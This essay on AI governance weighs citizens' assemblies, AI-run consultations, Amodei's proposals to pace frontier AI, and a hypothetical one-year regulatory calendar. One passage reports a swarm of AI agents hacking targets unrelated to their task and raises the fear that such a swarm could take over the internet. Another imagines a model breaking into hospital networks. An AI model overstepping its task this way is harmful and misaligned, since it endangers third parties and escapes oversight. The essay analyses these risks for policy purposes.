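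So a person's influence could depend on knowing how to write instructions or being able to afford a better model. Once everybody knows that wordy, stubborn agents do well, they will want one. The participants' preferences support this, since those whose agents were less cooperative liked having a representative more, relative to taking part themselves, and one participant complained that an agent had been "steamrolled". Organisers could cap the length of messages and rotate the speaking order, but stubbornness is harder to regulate because somebody with a strong and well-founded objection ought to be stubborn. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system.

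Agents can also be too agreeable. The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents wrote policies on how to govern swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed at the first opportunity every time, and the simulated people they represented were readily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum exposes disagreements. A real consultation on whether to release a model would need a similar constraint, or its organisers might mistake the agents' readiness to agree for public consent.

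AI representatives would be most useful for a decision that a company can't discuss openly. Members of a citizens' panel can't easily study the unpublished flaws of an unreleased model, but their representatives could read the test results on the company's computers and report only a verdict. The people represented would have to trust that verdict without seeing the reasons for it, even though the company being examined owned the computers that produced it. Anthis and colleagues mention private information as a possible use for such representatives but did not test it.

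### Users, models and companies

The largest and fastest exercises reach people through AI products. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026 and that no government has had such a channel to the public. She proposes using AI companies' models to question people worldwide within months, as the first stage of a slower plan.

However, frequent users of AI worry less about it than other people do. In Anthropic's (2026) survey, 70% of people who don't use AI feared that it would lead to job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. The heaviest users, about 6% of Americans, were less worried than the general public about every harm the survey listed. But similar shares of heavy users (74%) and the public (71%) wanted the government involved in regulation. A consultation of users may therefore give a fair idea of who the public thinks should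 make the rules, but understate how afraid the public is.

Organisers also narrow the sample on purpose. Anthropic's public constitution came only from people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. In trials without this filter, confused participants submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the answers more useful, but it also made the participants less representative of the public. An assembly would have addressed the confusion by teaching participants about the subject.

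The models used to summarise public opinion have biases of their own. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. The models also tended to reduce the range of moral views. OpenAI admits a related problem in its own exercise, where a different model might have interpreted the Spec differently and found different disagreements. Running the same answers through several companies' models would expose some of this bias, but not any bias that the models share.

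Fraud is a simpler danger. Polis usually identifies people by a browser cookie, so somebody who clears it can count as a new participant. Gelauff left out only two of several hundred conversations because he doubted the votes, but most of the conversations decided nothing worth cheating over. A poll that could delay a frontier model would attract far more determined cheats, some using AI agents to fill in the forms.

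The company running the exercise also has an interest in its outcome. In the public constitution, the partner organisation decided alone which statements to remove, which gave the process some independence. But *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) records that two people from each organisation turned the statements into principles together, and Anthropic's staff trained and tested the models. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote or generated the answers, supplied the model that interpreted the Spec and decided which changes to accept. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude asked its own users about AI and then classified their replies.

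None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, and both companies published their data and a frank list of weaknesses. The bias is more likely to come from the choice of questions, as Chwalisz complained. The companies asked how a chatbot should behave and what people hope for from AI, but not whether to release a particular model or how much risk of disaster is acceptable. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 43% for independent experts. People who don't trust AI companies with these decisions are unlikely to accept a company's account of public opinion.

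Governments can also run deliberation software. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes Engaged California, an AI-assisted platform on which the state government is holding a deliberation about AI's effects on work and society. The platform still has some connection to an AI company, because Tino Cuéllar, one of its leading designers, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

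### Is the reply now the slowest step?

Digital deliberation can collect opinions fast enough to keep up with model releases. Anthropic held its interviews in seven days but took about three months to publish the results. Its survey of Americans ended on 11 December 2025, and it published the results six months later, on 12 June 2026. OpenAI announced its grants in May 2023 and its first changes to the Model Spec based on a public exercise 27 months later, in August 2025. Much of that time went into inventing a method, so a second round should be quicker.

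Speeding up an assembly does little if officials take just as long to reply. Suppose an assembly takes 130 days to report and officials take another 105 to reply, about as long as East Belgium's parliament took to respond to an assembly on old age. If software cut the 130 days to 21, the process would still last 126 days, five-sixths of them spent waiting for the reply. OpenAI would release nearly two flagship models in that time.

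Advice on the Model Spec has a tighter deadline than that. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff usually write it to describe how models should behave now or up to three months ahead. Public advice that takes six months to arrive may concern a passage they have already rewritten. Staff also give final approval to every change, and nothing obliges them to respond to the public by a set date.

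Participants' time also limits how fast deliberation can go. Software can remove the travel and the weeks of recruitment, but a member who needs 30 hours to learn about a subject and discuss it still needs most of those hours. Spread over evenings and weekends, they would take three or four weeks, which fits within one release cycle.

The lack of a reply is a problem for organisers too. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) reports four recurring difficulties from workshops with 35 people from campaign and civic groups. One was showing how a process had reached its results and how those results affected policy. Software can help trace a recommendation back to the comments behind it, but it can't ensure that the recommendation affects policy.

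Companies can act quickly when they have to, as Anthropic did after the government's order on Fable 5. No such order required the companies to hold their public exercises.

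## How could slow and fast engagement be combined?

Some writers on AI would start with a quick online consultation and follow it with slower citizens' assemblies. Others would slow the technology down until deliberation can catch up.

### A quick draft, then slower assemblies

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. They hoped the United Nations would commission it. Its members would agree on limits for the technology and write a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies would turn these into policies. Three years later, the global assembly was still a proposal. In August 2026, Landemore published a new plan in *Noema* that starts with the fastest available method.

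| Stage | What happens | When | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultation | AI models question people worldwide, then draft a short statement of what they want from AI and what it must never do | Draft within months | Speed and numbers |
| Live online deliberation | People discuss the draft with one another, helped by AI facilitators | Slower to organise | People test and correct the models' reasons |
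| Citizens' assemblies | Local and national assemblies meet, with referendums where possible, followed by a global one | Over several years | A wider range of people, and official standing |

The global assembly could "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier text. The world will then at least have a draft if dangerous AI arrives before the assemblies have had time to replace it.

No court would enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which has become more influential over decades. She expects countries or companies that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. But American companies design most advanced chips, so this threat would have little force against the United States.

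Taiwan has tried something like the live online stage. Tang, then the country's digital minister, describes how organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, asking for ideas on a problem. Thousands of people volunteered, and the organisers chose a representative group from them. The group met online in 45 rooms of ten, and small language models combined their ideas, which would usually take human facilitators a week. A global version would need many more rooms and languages, but the method seems practical.

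### Does the first draft set the terms?

Landemore admits that a consultation of AI users would be unrepresentative and that the models would add their own biases. She responds that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void.

The comparison also shows how long a correction can take. The United States ratified its constitution in 1788 but did not guarantee women the vote until 1920, and for those 132 years most of the people with the best reason to change the text had no vote on it.

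A draft can also influence later participants without anyone intending it. People given a text tend to spend their time improving its sentences and may never raise a question it leaves out. A short statement that most people can endorse will leave out the most divisive questions, as Anthropic's public constitution did. Landemore would publish separate results for each region, so readers could see, for example, where Western concern for privacy differs from African and Indian interest in development. That would reveal disagreements between regions but not within them.

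Still, AI companies have already written their own rules, so if nobody publishes a public draft, however imperfect, later assemblies will start from the companies' documents. Landemore's claim that an early draft is better than none therefore seems right, provided the draft expires on a fixed date and nobody treats the omission of a subject as agreement.

Organisers could also measure the draft's influence by having half of the online rooms begin with the draft and half with only the questions. If the two halves reached similar conclusions, the draft would have done little harm. If they didn't, the assemblies should receive both texts.

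*Earning a social license for transformative AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposes another way to combine slow and fast engagement. After three months of lessons on AI, a representative council of 100 Americans would serve two-year terms and choose three constitutions for AI from a pool that includes some by AI companies. Choosing is much quicker than drafting, but it makes the problem of the first draft worse, because members could not choose an option that nobody had written.

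### Slowing the technology instead

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained that politics was too slow for AI. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He later also proposed slowing AI down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026).

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

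His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get the same continuing access to a company as its employees, check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination between democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
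- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want developers to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well, and that it would give the public more time to deliberate.

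An average assembly followed by a reply as slow as East Belgium's would take about 235 days, so both would fit within a year. But even two years would not have been enough for the French climate convention's proposals to become law.

Fitting the same 235 days between two model releases would be harder, because Anthropic would have to release new Opus models less than a third as often as it does now. Amodei's proposal limits how fast models improve, so it might not change the timing of releases. A company could release just as many models, with smaller improvements in each.

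Extra time also does not produce deliberation unless somebody organises it. None of Amodei's three steps gives ordinary citizens a role. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and a slower pace at the frontier. The list does not include public deliberation either.

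Many Americans would go further than Amodei. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In a Wall Street Journal poll cited in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) points out that polls indicate only broadly what people think of a policy. Members of an assembly could hear Amodei's reasons and decide whether they still wanted a pause.

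### Should companies set the pace?

Landemore and Tang (2026) report in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Only weeks before this agreement, Anthropic had seen no need to pause.

Dave Karpf, a critic who has long studied technology executives' writing, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be in charge of the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

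Karpf mainly criticizes the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that ignores them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for those jobs. If the industry's own backers pay them as well as employees, they will depend on the people they are meant to check. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

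Amodei's November essay partly answers this, because he now wants the law to require evaluators. Companies could then no longer send evaluators away, but the requirement would not settle who pays them. Karpf also suspects Amodei of favouring rules that Anthropic already follows and its competitors do not. A good rule could well fit that description too, so legislators need to judge each rule on its merits.

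The early evidence on voluntary pacing is not encouraging. On 30 November, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Anthropic had also warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies have to warn investors about almost anything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic plans to deploy such models, but a company that had firmly decided to wait for better verification methods would have less need to include it.

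Executives are also deciding on the public's behalf how much risk to take. Austin quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Altman doesn't put a number on the risk he would accept, and Austin objects that nobody elected him to set it.

### A witness that rivals can trust

Landemore and Tang doubt that the executives' agreement can stop the race, because companies are racing one another and the United States is racing China. Each government fears that the other will take advantage of any restraint, and American companies cite China when they argue against binding rules.

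Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what many people would call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, involves a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Everybody prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that somebody else will.

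Some invented payoffs for one AI company show how much trust this takes.

| | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| This company races | 4 | 4 |

Slowing down is the better choice if the company thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all its rivals will slow down too. With one rival, it needs to be more than 40% sure of that rival. If rivals decide independently, it needs to be about 80% sure of each one when there are four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), and just over 90% sure of each when there are nine.

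Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance more than force. Someone has to verify what each side is doing, and all sides have to trust the reports. Embedded evaluators can do some of the checking, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust their verdict, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

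Such an assembly could decide what counts as keeping to the agreed pace. It could not inspect a model itself, but it could hear evaluators explain in public whether each company had kept to that pace. Members chosen by lot would have no shares in the companies and no careers to protect.

Independence from governments would be harder. Organisers could hardly choose members by lottery in China without the state's permission, and a member from any country might be afraid to go home after voting against their government. Chinese officials may also distrust the purpose of the slowdown, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

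The argument also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a company that races while all its rivals slow down gets 12 instead of 4. Then racing is always better, and a trustworthy report that everyone else has slowed down only confirms that the company can win a lead. President Trump seems to see the contest with China this way. Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Penalties can change this. If the company is fined 3 for racing, it gets 9 by racing alone and 10 by slowing down with the others, so the game is a stag hunt again and a trusted witness is useful again. Karpf's demand for government enforcement and Landemore and Tang's demand for assurance therefore complement each other quite well. An assembly can supply some of the assurance, but only governments can impose the fine.

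Tang (2026) makes a similar point about shared rules in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, recalling that investors pushed companies to replace ozone-damaging refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol had set an end date for them.

### A one-year calendar

A single country could combine slow and fast engagement without waiting for a global agreement. In advance, it could pass a law that lets its regulator restrict AI models and sets deadlines for official replies. It could also have a standing citizens' body and a list of 1,000 residents, chosen by lot, who have agreed to answer questions online at short notice.

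| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The government publishes the question for a citizens' assembly, and recruitment starts |
| 26 March | The assembly meets for the first time |
| 11 May | The assembly reports on tolerable risks, limits on officials' emergency powers, and the events that should trigger an online consultation |
| 30 June | The government must have replied |
| 1 July | The new rules take effect, with test thresholds chosen by the regulator |
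| 1 October | The standing body starts its first review |
| 30 November | The standing body reports |
| 31 December | The regulator must have replied to the review |

The assembly takes the usual 130 days. The government has 50 days to reply, about half the time East Belgium's parliament needed. Officials would therefore have to attend the last sessions and start drafting the reply early, as they did in Paris.

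Landemore puts the quick consultation first and the assembly last. This calendar reverses that order, so officials have the assembly's considered judgement to apply when something goes wrong, but they have no rules for the first six months. A quick consultation in January could supply temporary rules, which would expire on 30 June whatever happened.

Taiwan offers a precedent for consulting the public when a new danger appears. According to Tang, its digital ministry now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk and invites people harmed by that kind of system. Tang began this policy as minister, so the account may be flattering. Inviting those affected is a good addition to choosing participants by lot, since a random draw might include none of them.

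The calendar works best for models that the developer can still restrict after release. *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (SayIt, 2026), a transcript of a talk by Tang, recommends in a heading that people experiment freely where mistakes are reversible, and face stricter testing, accountability and institutional limits where they are not. By that rule, a developer should have to pass the tests, and wait for any consultation they trigger, before publishing a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed.

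Tang would also apply different speeds to different kinds of AI. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang says that translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for poorly understood systems should go to uses known to be safe. This is sensible for specialised tools but harder to apply to a frontier model, because the same model may be able to both translate a letter and break into a network.

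### One surprising release

Suppose the assembly has said how much risk of a serious attack on hospitals it will tolerate. The regulator has turned this into a threshold: a model may break into a simulated hospital network in no more than 5 of 20 attempts. On 1 September a developer releases a model that has passed the developer's own tests.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 0 | The developer releases the model |
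| 4 September | 3 | The regulator's testers find that it breaks into the network in 12 of 20 attempts |
| 5 September | 4 | The regulator orders the developer to block hacking requests for 30 days |
| 6–12 September | 5–11 | The residents on the list answer questions online |
| 19 September | 18 | The organisers publish the checked results |
| 26 September | 25 | The regulator must have extended, narrowed or lifted the order, and given its reasons |
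| 5 October | 34 | The order expires unless the regulator has extended it |

The order stays within the limits that the assembly set in May, so officials need not wait for permission. The residents do not have to judge the test results. They answer a question that the assembly could not have foreseen: should the regulator apply the block to everyone, exempt approved hospitals, or lift it? Hospitals' security staff want to use the model to find weaknesses before criminals do, but every exemption creates another way for the model to be misused.

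If 61% chose the exemption and the regulator narrowed the order on 24 September, the public would have influenced a decision about a particular model within 23 days of its release.

If the developer releases a successor after 70 days, on 10 November, the standing body will not have finished its review. The threshold will already apply to the new model, and the developer will have known about it since July. On 30 November the standing body will report on whether the regulator kept within its limits and whether 5 attempts in 20 is still a suitable threshold for the assembly's tolerance.

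A badly chosen trigger could exhaust participants by consulting them too often. If developers release 20 models a year and a quarter of the models fail the test, the same 1,000 people will face five consultations a year, and fewer of them will answer each time. They also have only a week to learn about the subject, so the organisers should ask them to apply the assembly's judgement, not replace it.

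### If nobody has to reply

Without the June deadline, most of this would not happen. The French government took 234 days to turn the climate convention's report into a bill. At that pace, the bill based on the assembly's report of 11 May would reach parliament on 31 December. When the model came out in September, the country would have no agreed tolerance, trigger or limits on emergency powers, and officials would have to improvise. At East Belgium's pace, a reply would arrive on 24 August, leaving the regulator eight days to choose its thresholds.

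Suppose the government meets the June deadline, but nobody has to respond to the results of the online consultation in September. The organisers publish them on the 19th and the regulator says nothing. If the order expires by default, the developer gets its way by waiting until 5 October. If it renews by default, officials can keep an emergency measure for months without defending it. In both cases the regulator can ignore the exemption that most residents chose.

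The law could discourage the regulator from failing to respond. If the regulator missed its deadline, the residents' preferred option could take effect for 30 days, as long as it fell within the assembly's limits, and the law could require the head of the regulator to explain the delay to parliament. The regulator could still overrule the residents at any time by publishing its reasons.

Even then, officials could publish poor reasons and move on. The assembly will have disbanded by September, and the 1,000 people who answered the questionnaire are not an organised group. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should instead study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. In this example, a health workers' union or a patients' association could press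 the regulator for better reasons in October, and again when the next model fails the test.
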